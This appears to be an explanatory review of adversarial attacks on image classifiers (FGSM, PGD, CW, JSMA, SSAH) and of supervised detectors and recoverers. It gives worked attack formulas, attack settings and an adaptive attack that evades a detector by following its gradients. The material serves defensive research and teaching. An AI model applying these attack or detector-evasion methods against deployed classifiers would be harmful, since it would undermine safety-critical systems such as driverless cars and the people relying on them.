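# Supervised detection and recovery of adversarial images: how the methods work and why their need for labelled data limits their use

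## Adversarial images, and what detection and recovery try to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known examples are pictures altered to fool an image classifier, typically a neural network, which takes in pixel values and returns a class such as "cat" or "stop sign". In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a network return a different class. For example, the network classified one of their altered pictures of a vehicle as an ostrich. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the practical worry with a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered the stop sign.

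Engineers can protect a classifier by changing it, or they can leave it unchanged and put a detector or a recoverer in front of it. A detector identifies whether an incoming image is clean or attacked, and a recoverer restores an attacked image so that the classifier classifies it correctly. Many detectors and recoverers learn from examples that people must first prepare and label.

### How a small change flips a classifier

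Write x for the clean image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and δ for the perturbation, meaning the change to each pixel. The attacked image is then

x' = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest size that the attacker may use. The attack succeeds if the target model (the classifier under attack) gives x' a different class from x. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review of detectors, define the attacker's goal in essentially this way. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class; a targeted attack aims at one that the attacker has chosen.

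Without a bound on the size of the change, the attacker could swap in another picture, so it matters a lot how size is measured. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common measures. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. They add that none of these matches human perception perfectly.

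A picture of three grey pixels is enough to show the mechanism. Let x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.30), and let the classifier compute the score

f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.3

and output "cat" if the score is positive, "dog" if it is negative. Here the score is 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the output is "cat". Now move every pixel by 0.03, each in the direction that lowers the score: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. The new image is x' = (0.47, 0.43, 0.27), its score is −0.07, and the output is "dog". Brightening all three pixels by the same 0.03 would have left the score at 0.23 and the cat a cat. The signs do the damage.

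Which attack changes the image least depends on how the change is measured. Under L∞, each pixel has to move by about 0.022 to reach the boundary. Under L2, the smallest change is −f(x)w/‖w‖², where w is the list of weights. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) starts from this formula. Here it gives roughly (−0.021, +0.028, −0.014), a distance of 0.037. Under L0, it is enough to change one pixel, raising the second from 0.40 to just over 0.45.

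With only three pixels, the steps still have to be visible, but real images have many thousands of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show why this matters in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n while the change to each pixel stays the same. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. With ε = 0.25, a large step that still leaves the digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%.

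They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around a given image, but this is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which clean images and their attacked versions fell in different linear regions of the network, and the network was less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The three-pixel example correctly shows how small changes add up, but it does not establish why deep networks are vulnerable.

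### Seven attacks

A deep network has no single list of weights that shows how each pixel affects the output, so most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and its gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value rises. In their 2024 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) paper, *Rethinking Self-supervised Learning for Cross-domain Adversarial Sample Recovery*, Li, Angelov and Suri ran their main experiments with seven attack algorithms.

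Three of the seven attacks try to maximize the loss within a fixed L∞ bound. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes each pixel by ε in a single step, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many smaller steps and clips each pixel back to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is nearly the same but starts from a random point inside the bound. Li and colleagues set the bounds at 0.008 for FGSM, 0.03 for BIM and 0.01 for PGD. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, these bounds are about 2, 8 and 3 on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary 8-bit image. Their PGD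 step, 0.02, is larger than the bound, so each step moves the pixels to the edge of the permitted range.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. DeepFool minimises the L2 distance to the nearest class boundary. It treats the network as linear, applies the formula above, and repeats from the new point. CW minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that keeps falling until the wrong class's score exceeds the others by a set margin.

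The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues, limits how many pixels it changes. It ranks pixels by how strongly each one moves the output towards the attacker's chosen class and alters only the top few. On handwritten digits, it reached the chosen class 97% of the time while changing about 4% of the pixels on average. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced the last of the seven attacks, SSAH, which has no fixed pixel bound. SSAH pushes the network's internal description of the image away from its description of the original. It also penalises changes to coarse, low-frequency content, so the perturbation ends up in edges and texture.

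These attacks alter images quite differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, Luo and colleagues measured an average L2 distance of 1.28 for PGD, 0.85 for BIM, 0.39 for CW and 0.26 for SSAH, with success rates above 99.9% for all four. The comparison slightly favours CW and SSAH, since PGD and BIM do not try to minimise the change once it is within the bound. Still, a defence trained on PGD images has seen nothing much like an SSAH image. An attack is therefore called seen if it was used to make the defence's training data, and unseen otherwise.

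An attack can also fail. Kurakin and colleagues note that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, but they still call every image the methods produce "adversarial". In their tests on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, FGSM at its weakest settings cut the target model's accuracy by half, so the model still classified many of the attacked images correctly.

### What the attacker knows

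An attacker with white-box access has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. All seven attacks, in their original form, rely on this access. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit images and observe the outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "grey-box" for the case in between, where the attacker has the training data but does not know the architecture.

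An attacker without access to a network's gradients can still succeed because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network tends to fool others trained for the same task. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which attackers used black-box access to train a substitute model, attacked the substitute, and applied the results to the original model. For this reason, they treat white-box access as a realistic and cautious assumption. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and attacked photographs of a washing machine and viewed them through a phone's image-recognition app. The app recognised the clean print and misclassified attacked ones, although the attack had not used the app's model.

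Attackers also differ in what they know about the defence. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its type but has neither its architecture nor its training data, and one who knows everything about it. An attack built with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. It is a much harder test than the same seven algorithms run against a target model by an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

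### Harden, reject or repair

Hardening changes the target model itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote the standard recipe, adversarial training, as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of the average, over images x with class y, of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and L is the loss. The inner part finds the worst perturbation for each training image, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little harm. In 2017 their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. The method also needed considerably larger networks than clean images alone would. Anyone already using a classifier has to retrain it to apply the method.

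Rejection leaves the target model unchanged. A detector examines the image first, and if it flags an attack, the system withholds the image or ignores the classifier's answer. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes detection as a complement to robust models, since it flags suspect inputs without making the model more resistant. Detection also doesn't identify what the picture shows. A photo-upload service can hold a flagged picture for a person to check, but a moving car has less time for human review. Every detector also flags some clean images, and the share of clean images it flags is its false alarm rate.

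Recovery aims to let the system give an answer even when an image is adversarial. The recoverer estimates x from x' and passes the estimate to the unchanged target model. Clean images aren't labelled as such in deployment, so unless a detector sorts the images first, the recoverer processes all of them and must avoid damaging the clean ones.

In practice, detection and recovery overlap. Li and colleagues describe networks that reconstruct the clean image and then compare the reconstruction with the input. A large difference suggests an attack, and the reconstruction can serve as the repaired image.

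### Three things that papers call "labels"

A method that "needs labels" may need any of three things. An attack label marks a training image as clean or attacked. A class label states what the image shows, such as "cat". A clean partner is the original image from which an attacked one was made, and attacked images stored with their clean partners are called paired data. Although a clean partner is an image rather than a label, it plays the same role in training because it is the correct answer with which the network's output is compared.

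Li and colleagues use the word in all three senses. They mean attack labels when they write that annotators struggle to mark imperceptible attacks. They appear to mean class labels when they fault a rival method for computing its loss from a predicted label and a true label. When they define self-supervised recovery as recovery without paired training data, the missing label is the clean image that would be paired with each adversarial one.

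The meaning of "supervised" also varies. Aldahdooh and colleagues call a detector supervised if its training data include attacked images and unsupervised if it learns only from clean ones, whether or not it uses class labels. For recovery methods, "supervised" usually means trained on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals.

| Kind of method | Attack labels | Class labels | Clean partners |
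|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the target model | No | Yes | No |
| Detector trained on clean and attacked images | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Detector trained on clean images only | No | In some methods | No |
| Recoverer trained on pairs | No; the pair already shows which image is which | Not by itself | Yes |
| Recoverer trained on unpaired images | In effect yes; it needs one clean set and one attacked set | Not by itself | No |

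The table shows what each method uses in training, but making the attacked images can also require a class label. The formulas for FGSM, BIM and PGD all contain y, the class that the attack tries to move the image away from, while SSAH doesn't use it. A detector that doesn't use class labels itself may therefore have been trained on attacks that required them.

### The claim that labels hold supervised methods back

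Li and colleagues, who propose a recoverer trained on unpaired images, acknowledge that supervised methods score well on benchmarks but object that "heavy dependence on labels and datasets constrains their use in real-world applications". They single out three of the methods they criticize. The first trains a local network as a stand-in for a remote target model and uses it to filter out attacked images that are unlikely to fool the target. The second, their own earlier work, puts fuzzy logic into a decoder so that the gap between prediction and label becomes a matter of degree. The third generates negative noise, an estimate of the perturbation with its sign reversed, and reconstructs the whole image.

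They give three reasons. First, attacks that people cannot see are slow and difficult to label, and annotators make mistakes, especially when they do not know the field the images come from. Second, a system in service is likely to encounter attack algorithms and kinds of image that were not in its training data, and a supervised method cannot learn from the attacked images it records in use. Third, supervised training is task-specific. The network learns one mapping from inputs to outputs using matched examples, which makes it hard to adapt to another task later.

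The mismatch could remain even if every label were correct and took no work to attach, because it depends on which attacks and images the training set contains.

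## Making the labelled training set, and filtering it with a local network

The builder of a supervised detector or recoverer decides what goes into the training set before training starts. The builder chooses clean images, a target model, and attacks and their strengths, then runs the attacks and stores each attacked image with its original. Some attacked images will fail to fool the target model, and the builder must also decide what to do with those.

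### From clean images to stored pairs

The clean images usually come from public collections. Li, Angelov and Suri, in *Adversarial Attack Detection via Fuzzy Predictions*, use four: CIFAR-10; ILSVRC, the competition version of ImageNet; ImageNet-R, which holds paintings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet classes; and COCO, photographs of everyday scenes with several objects in each. They report drawing 50,000 images from each for training, 10,000 for validation (tuning the settings) and 10,000 for testing. But CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images and ImageNet-R only 30,000, so drawing 70,000 from either must repeat some pictures. If the same picture lands in both the training and test data, the detector's score will partly reflect memorisation of the training pictures. It is safer to split the clean images before attacking them, so that every altered version of a picture stays in the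 same set as its original.

The next step is to choose a target model, because a gradient attack needs a particular network to attack. Li and colleagues give settings for all seven attacks but don't name the classifier they attacked, in this paper or in their recovery paper, so anyone repeating the work has to pick one. A single classifier won't work for all four collections, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand. A COCO photograph of a dog on a sofa has no single correct class, so whoever builds the training set must also decide what counts as misclassifying it.

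FGSM, BIM and PGD use the class y, which the builder can take from the dataset or from the target model's prediction for the clean image. Using the prediction lets the builder work with unlabelled photographs. But if the model misclassifies the clean image, the attack pushes it away from a wrong class and may push it to the correct one.

Saving the results as ordinary image files can alter the perturbations, because these files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A change of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale is 2.55 of these levels, which rounds to 3, so the saved perturbation is about 18% larger than the bound allowed. A DeepFool or CW change smaller than half a level disappears. The builder can keep the exact decimal values, or round them and then check again whether the image still fools the model. Rounding is closer to what an attacker who uploads image files could achieve. It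 also saves space. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, 140,000 colour images take about 21 gigabytes as whole numbers and 84 as 32-bit decimals.

Each clean image has to be resized in the same way as its adversarial counterpart and saved in the same file format. Otherwise a detector can separate the two groups by their compression and learn nothing about attacks.

### What the attack settings put into the data

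A builder can fix the strength of each attack or vary it. *Fuzzy Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier paper by Li, Angelov and Suri, uses three attacks (FGSM, PGD and SSAH) and draws what it calls the error rate, apparently the size of the change, at random between 0.01 and 0.04. Their later papers use seven attacks, each with one fixed setting. The later FGSM strength, 0.008, is below the whole of the earlier range, so the earlier training data would have contained no FGSM images that faint.

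The published PGD setting, a bound of 0.01 with a step of 0.02 repeated 40 times, has a stranger effect. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, write the PGD update in its usual form:

xₙ₊₁ = Proj[ xₙ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₙ) ]

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any value that has gone past the bound back to the bound. Because the step here is twice the bound, every update puts a pixel at exactly +0.01 or −0.01 from its original value, wherever it was before. The previous position drops out, and the update becomes

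xₙ₊₁ = x + 0.01 · sign(gradient of the loss at xₙ)

This is FGSM with a strength of 0.01, except that the gradient comes from the previous attacked image instead of the clean one. Over the forty repetitions, a pixel can switch between being raised and lowered, but it always ends up the full 0.01 from its clean value. If its gradient keeps changing sign, the pixel keeps flipping between the two values.

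So in a training set made this way, nearly every pixel of every PGD image differs from the original by exactly 0.01. The exceptions are pixels already close to black or white and those with a zero gradient. FGSM images show the same uniform shift, but of 0.008. BIM, with a bound of 0.03 and a step of 0.01, can leave pixels at several distances from their original values. A detector could learn to recognise the uniform shift and then do worse on PGD run with an ordinary small step, a possibility Li and colleagues do not test.

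The setting might be a misprint, but the same numbers appear in the fuzzy-prediction paper, the recovery paper and a third paper on detection. The projection also has to be working, because without it forty steps of 0.02 could move a pixel by 0.8, most of the way from black to white.

### Who does the labelling?

The third paper, *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Li, Angelov and Suri, 2024), repeats the recovery paper's argument about labelling effort, describing attacks that people cannot see as "challenging to label manually".

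When someone builds a training set, the program that adds the perturbation can record "attacked" beside the file it writes, and the clean partner is the file it started from. The label is correct however faint the perturbation is, whereas a person given only the finished image would have to judge whether someone had altered it. In the fuzzy-prediction paper, Li and colleagues attack clean images with a chosen algorithm and label each result with the algorithm and the dataset, without human annotators.

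Li and colleagues propose a recoverer that trains on unpaired images as an alternative to training on pairs. Its attacked images also come from running an attack algorithm, in this case on 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. The recoverer doesn't need the clean original of each attacked image, but whoever ran the attack would already have those originals.

Defenders in radio engineering also have to choose between generating attacked examples and collecting them. Dong and colleagues protect a network that identifies how a transmitter has encoded its signal. Generating attacked samples is easier for them than collecting them, so they retrain the network on samples generated in advance to reduce the number they must collect from a system in operation.

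The argument about labelling effort is much stronger for images collected from a deployed system. Suppose a photo-upload site suspects that a few hundred of its million stored pictures are adversarial. The site didn't run the attack itself, so it has no record of which pictures those are, and staff can't pick them out by eye. Even if someone identified them, the site couldn't make pairs because it doesn't have the clean originals. This makes it hard to learn from live traffic, even with the unpaired recoverer, which still needs a set of images known to be attacked.

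### The price of coverage

Running attacks takes computing time, and the published settings show roughly how much. The table counts gradient steps, each of which is one forward and backward pass through the target model for one image.

| Attack | Published setting | Gradient steps per image | Steps for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Bound 0.008 | 1 | 50,000 |
| BIM | Bound 0.03, step 0.01, 10 steps | 10 | 500,000 |
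| DeepFool | 20 steps | Up to 20, each needing gradients for several classes | Up to 1 million, before counting classes |
| PGD | Bound 0.01, step 0.02, 40 steps | 40 | 2 million |
| CW | 500 steps | 500 | 25 million |
| SSAH | α = 0.01 | No step count given | – |
| JSMA | γ = 0.02 | Depends on image size | – |

CW accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the steps that can be counted. At an assumed but plausible speed of 500 image gradients a second, a graphics processor would take about 14 hours to run 25 million steps. Four datasets of that size would take a little over two days. A person labelling 50,000 images at five seconds each would need about 69 hours, and the labels would be unreliable.

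JSMA may need even more computation on large images. If γ is the largest share of colour values that the attack may change, and it changes two values per round as in the original version, it can run for at most about 30 rounds on a CIFAR-10 image and about 1,500 on a 224 × 224 image. A builder on a small budget could reasonably run it on small images only.

None of this is prohibitive for one target model and a handful of attacks. The trouble starts when the builder tries to cover everything the defence might meet. For an experiment on unfamiliar attacks and datasets, Li and colleagues made a smaller training set for their fuzzy detector from 5,000 images in each of four datasets:

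5,000 images × 4 datasets × 7 attacks = 140,000 labelled images

The paper also states that each image receives one randomly chosen attack, which would give only 20,000 attacked images. The multiplication applies only if every image receives all seven attacks.

The 140,000 images are altered versions of only 20,000 different pictures, seven of each. Using more attacks adds variety to the perturbations but not to the subject matter. If the builder adds the 20,000 clean originals, 87.5% of the images in the set are attacked, so a detector can reach 87.5% accuracy by labelling every image "attacked". The usual remedy is to sample clean and attacked images equally in training, or to give each clean image more weight.

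That set has one strength per attack and, at best, one target model per dataset. Suppose a builder wants four strengths and three target models for each dataset. The number of combinations is then

7 attacks × 4 strengths × 4 datasets × 3 target models = 336

At 5,000 images per combination, this comes to 1.68 million attacked images. CW accounts for 48 of the combinations and 120 million gradient steps. An extra attack adds 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, and an extra target model for one dataset adds 7 × 4 = 28.

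Builders can reduce the number of attacked images they need. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes a detection method that changes how the classifier itself is trained and needs attacked images for only about 10% of the training data. This reduces the work for each combination but not the number of combinations, and builders still can't make training images for an attack that nobody has published yet.

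Li and colleagues also argue in the fuzzy-prediction paper that it is not feasible to obtain labelled images for all possible attack algorithms. This is a better argument than the one about annotators, because the defender can produce labelled images without annotators for any attack they can run, but can't get them for other attacks.

### Attacked images that fool nobody

Since attacks can fail, the builder of the training set must decide whether "attacked" means that a program altered the image or that the alteration worked. Published definitions differ. Li and colleagues train their fuzzy detectors on images marked clean or attacked, and describe no check on whether each attack succeeded. *Conformal Shield* (2024), which presents a detector for radio-signal classifiers, counts an input as attacked only if the alteration changes the classifier's prediction. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal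 Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) requires the prediction to differ from the true class.

The last two conditions give different results when the model misclassifies the clean image. For example, the model might classify a clean picture of a cat as "dog". If it also classifies the altered picture as "dog", the picture meets the condition of Zhang and colleagues, although the attack did not change the model's answer. If it classifies the altered picture as "cat", the picture meets the condition in *Conformal Shield*, although the attack corrected the mistake. A builder can avoid both cases by attacking only images that the target model classifies correctly.

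Whether to keep failed attacks in the training set depends on what the model is for. A detector meant to warn that someone is probing the system should be trained on them, because they are also evidence of probing. If the detector is meant to prevent wrong answers, flagging failed attacks means rejecting images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. For a recoverer, failed attacks are usually worth keeping, since the original clean image is still the right output.

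Removing failed attempts also changes the mix of attacks. If FGSM succeeds on half of 10,000 images and CW succeeds on all of them, the filtered set has twice as many CW images as FGSM images. Running FGSM on more images can restore the balance, though the images it succeeds on may be the ones that are easier to attack.

### DTBA, an attack that became a baseline defence

A defender who owns the target model can check whether an attack succeeded simply by running the attacked image through the model once. Checking is slower and often more expensive with a remote model, which the defender can reach only by sending inputs and reading answers. The first of the three methods that Li and colleagues single out in their recovery paper appears to solve this by using a local network instead.

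The method, DTBA, comes from Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning*. It attacks automatic modulation classifiers rather than image classifiers. These networks identify the scheme a transmitter used to encode information in a radio signal, and engineers use them to monitor the airwaves and find illegal transmissions. Attacks on them can also be protective. Zhang and colleagues describe a sender who alters a signal slightly so that an eavesdropper's network misidentifies it.

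Qi and colleagues train a local model on signals that the remote target has labelled, then make altered signals that fool the local model. They use the same model to estimate how likely each altered signal is to cause a misclassification, and delete those that look ineffective before sending any to the target. They report that the attack needs fewer resources and succeeds more often, and that its transfer to the target improves by more than 20%.

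Other radio researchers correctly read the paper as describing an attack. Zhang and colleagues list it among attacks, credit it with needing far fewer queries to the target, and discuss defences separately. Li and colleagues, however, have presented it as a defence in four papers. In *Fuzzy Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks*, they include it in their review of detection techniques and write that the local model serves "to detect and delete perturbed samples from the dataset". The fuzzy-prediction paper uses almost the same wording. The self-supervised detection paper marks DTBA as supervised in its results table. The recovery paper is closer to the original because it mentions deleting invalid adversarial examples, but it still places the method under supervised detection and recovery.

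The difference affects what the filter leaves behind. In the original, every input is altered before it reaches the filter, which keeps those most likely to do harm, whereas a filter that deleted perturbed samples would leave clean data. The probability of misclassification, which Qi and colleagues estimate, is also the wrong quantity for a detector. It should be low for a failed attack, even though the input has been altered, and could be high for a clean input that is hard to classify.

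Li and colleagues say that they reproduced the competing methods from the original publications and ran them on the same data as their own. They don't explain how they adapted DTBA, which is an attack, to detect or recover images, so the DTBA scores in their tables come from a version whose design is unknown.

DTBA is also poor evidence for the claim that the need for labelled data limits the use of these methods. Its local model is trained on labels from the target rather than from human annotators, so the method depends on access to the target and on the number of queries it allows, which Zhang and colleagues note is often limited.

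Qi later co-authored a defence with a different design. *A Robust Signal Modulation Recognition Method Against Black-Box Detection Attack* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2023) uses knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from the outputs of another, to harden the signal classifier itself against attack. It does not filter incoming signals.

### Using the same filter to clean a training set

A defender can still use the idea. For example, a shop might sort customers' photographs with a vendor's classifier, paying for each answer and having no access to the gradients. The shop trains a local model on the vendor's answers and attacks that model. It wants to keep only the attacked images that would also fool the vendor's model, so that only those are labelled "attacked" in its training set.

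In this invented example the shop makes 5,000 images with FGSM and 5,000 with CW, and keeps those that the local model misreads.

| | FGSM | CW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images made on the local model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Kept, because they fool the local model | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Kept, and they fool the vendor's model too | 1,900 | 1,500 | 3,400 |
| Discarded, but they would have fooled the vendor's model | 600 | 0 | 600 |

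Before filtering, 4,000 of the 10,000 images (40%) fool the vendor's model. After filtering, 3,400 of the remaining 7,500 (45%) do. The filter achieves very little because CW searches for a small change that gets past the local model's boundary, so nearly all its images pass a test run on that same model. The vendor's model has a slightly different boundary, and 3,500 of the 5,000 CW images do not cross it.

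The filtered set also has the wrong mix of attacks. FGSM produced 2,500 (63%) of the 4,000 images that fool the vendor's model, but only a third of the filtered set. A detector trained on that set would learn mostly from CW images, most of which don't fool the model it is supposed to protect.

Since the local model gives probabilities, the shop can set a stricter test and keep an image only if the local model is, say, 90% sure of the wrong class. Suppose this leaves 2,700 images, of which 2,100, or 78%, fool the vendor's model. That is a higher share than before, but the shop has now lost 1,900 of the 4,000 images it was looking for. The remaining images all fool the local model by a wide margin, so the training data lacks attacks that only just work or that exploit a weakness the local model doesn't share. The detector may let these attacks through later.

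A second local model with a different architecture would reduce the circularity, because the CW images were not made to fool that model. It wouldn't help with weaknesses that only the vendor's model has.

Leaving the discarded images out of the training set is safer than relabelling them "clean". The filter classed them as harmless, but 600 of them fool the vendor's model, so with that label the detector would learn to let working attacks through.

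The shop can measure the damage without paying for 10,000 answers by sending the vendor 400 images picked at random from the kept group and 400 from the discarded group. This would estimate the share of working attacks in each group to within about five percentage points. Splitting the samples by attack would also reveal the problem with CW, but each estimate would be less precise.

These labels go out of date when the vendor updates its model. Some images that used to fool the model no longer will, and others will start to, so the shop has to check them again. A label that records only whether a program altered the image stays correct.

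## Training a detector on the target model's internal signals

Many supervised detectors are trained on labelled clean and attacked images, using the target model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) instead of the pixels. For an attack to work, a tiny change to the pixels has to change the model's final answer, so its effect must grow somewhere in the layers. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes how the features of an attacked image gradually move from the correct class to the wrong one as they pass through the layers.

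### The standard recipe

1. Pass every clean and attacked training image through the target model, keeping its weights fixed.
2. Record signals from one or more layers as a list of numbers, called features.
3. Train a binary classifier that takes these features and outputs p, the probability that the image is attacked.
4. Choose a threshold, and flag every image whose p is above it.

Step 3 usually minimises the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for an attacked image and y = 0 for a clean one, the loss over N images is

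L = −(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

An attacked image that gets p = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one that gets p = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most.

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier to train this way. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose there are two features, u and v, where u measures how far an image's activations lie from those typical of its predicted class and v measures how unusual its surroundings are. Training starts from z = 1.5u + 2v − 3 and uses four invented images.

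| Image | u | v | Attack label | p at the start | p after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | Clean | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | Clean | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.4 | Attacked | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | Attacked | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The initial loss is 0.447. Its gradient for each weight is the average of (p − y) times the feature, which is −0.056 for u and −0.146 for v. The gradient for the constant is −0.088. A step of size 1 against the gradient gives z = 1.556u + 2.146v − 2.912, and the loss falls to 0.421. The weight on v rises most because v separates the two groups better than u, which is higher for clean image B than for attacked image D. Calculating the loss and its gradient requires the attack labels, y.

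After this step, a threshold of 0.5 misses D, 0.4 catches both attacked images, and 0.35 also flags B, which is clean. A builder with real data can set the threshold using clean images alone. For example, they can score 1,000 clean images that the detector has not seen and put the threshold just below the 50th-highest score, which gives a false alarm rate of 5% on those images. They still need attacked images to measure how many attacks that threshold catches.

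Detectors differ mainly in the signals they use in step 2. The best-known choices date from 2016 to 2018, and their scores come from tests on the networks and attacks of that time.

### Attaching a small network to a layer

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, let the detector learn its own features. They attached a small convolutional network to one layer of a trained classifier and generated one adversarial version of each training image. They then trained the attached network with the cross-entropy loss to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones. The classifier's weights stayed frozen, so its predictions did not change.

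On CIFAR-10, the protected network had 32 layers and classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly. The detector was trained on 45,000 clean images and the same number of attacked ones. It was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for those that pushed it below 10%. Half the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%. The test set included an attacked version of every clean image, even if the attack had failed, which may partly explain why weaker attacks were harder to detect.

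The detector worked best when attached to a middle layer for FGSM and BIM, and to a later layer for DeepFool. The builder therefore needs attack labels both to train the detector and to decide where to attach it. The detector itself doesn't use class labels.

In a second experiment, on ten classes of ImageNet, detectors were at least 85% accurate except on the weakest setting of an L2 version of BIM, where they did no better than chance. A detector trained on the strongest setting of the same attack reached 78% on the weakest one, so the activations did contain usable evidence that the detector trained on the weakest setting had not learned to use. Someone whose detector stays at 50% could reasonably try training it on stronger attacks before ruling out that layer.

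Metzen and colleagues also built an adaptive attack, which follows the gradients of both the classifier and the detector:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip[ xₙ + α((1 − σ) · sign(gradient of the classifier's loss) + σ · sign(gradient of the detector's loss)) ]

The setting σ controls how much effort goes into fooling the detector. At 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's stayed below 30%. A second detector was then trained against this attack, with σ drawn at random and new attacked images made for every batch. Its accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ. With this training method, the builder can no longer make the attacked images once and store them, because each one depends on the detector's weights at the time it is made.

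*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) attaches a separate detector to every intermediate layer and combines their outputs, which avoids having to choose a single layer. It reports average accuracies of 92.74% and 90.53% on two datasets across four attacks. However, every detector needs attack labels for training.

### Giving the classifier an "adversarial" class

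A builder can train the classifier itself to recognise attacks instead of adding a detector. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, began with a statistical test that compares a batch of inputs with the training data. The test works on raw inputs and needs no trained detector, but it typically needs a batch of 50 attacked inputs to detect an attack reliably, and it cannot identify which inputs in a batch were attacked.

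They therefore trained a model on the clean data, attacked it, and then trained a new model with K + 1 classes, where K is the number of ordinary classes and the extra class contains every attacked image. Each training batch was two-thirds clean and one-third attacked images. This method uses class labels and attack labels in the same loss, because the network must both classify clean images and reject attacked ones.

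On MNIST, a set of small handwritten-digit images, the new model put 99.78% of FGSM images with a strength of 0.2 in the extra class, after training at a strength of 0.275. It caught 83.76% of JSMA images and misclassified nearly all the rest. The false alarm rate was about 0.5%. Accuracy on clean digits dropped from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, a loss that a detector attached to a frozen model avoids.

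The method did much worse on Android malware. FGSM misled the original model on 92.3% of inputs and the retrained one on 92.2%. Retraining on JSMA examples didn't stop that attack either, but it forced the attacker to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later work defeated their approach with optimisation-based attacks, which take more computation.

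It is hard to know how well this method would work on a classifier with a thousand classes. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, points out that the tests used small models with few classes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes an alternative in which one network sorts attacked images from clean ones and another classifies only the images that pass.

### Summarising filter outputs, and a simple repair

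Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, chose their features by hand. They started with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They used it to compare the activations that clean and attacked ImageNet images produce at a late layer of VGG-16, a widely used classifier. Attacked images varied less than clean ones along the leading directions and more along the last ones, where clean images hardly vary.

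A classifier built on those last directions separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li dropped it because the target model barely uses these directions, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the differences along them and still fool the model.

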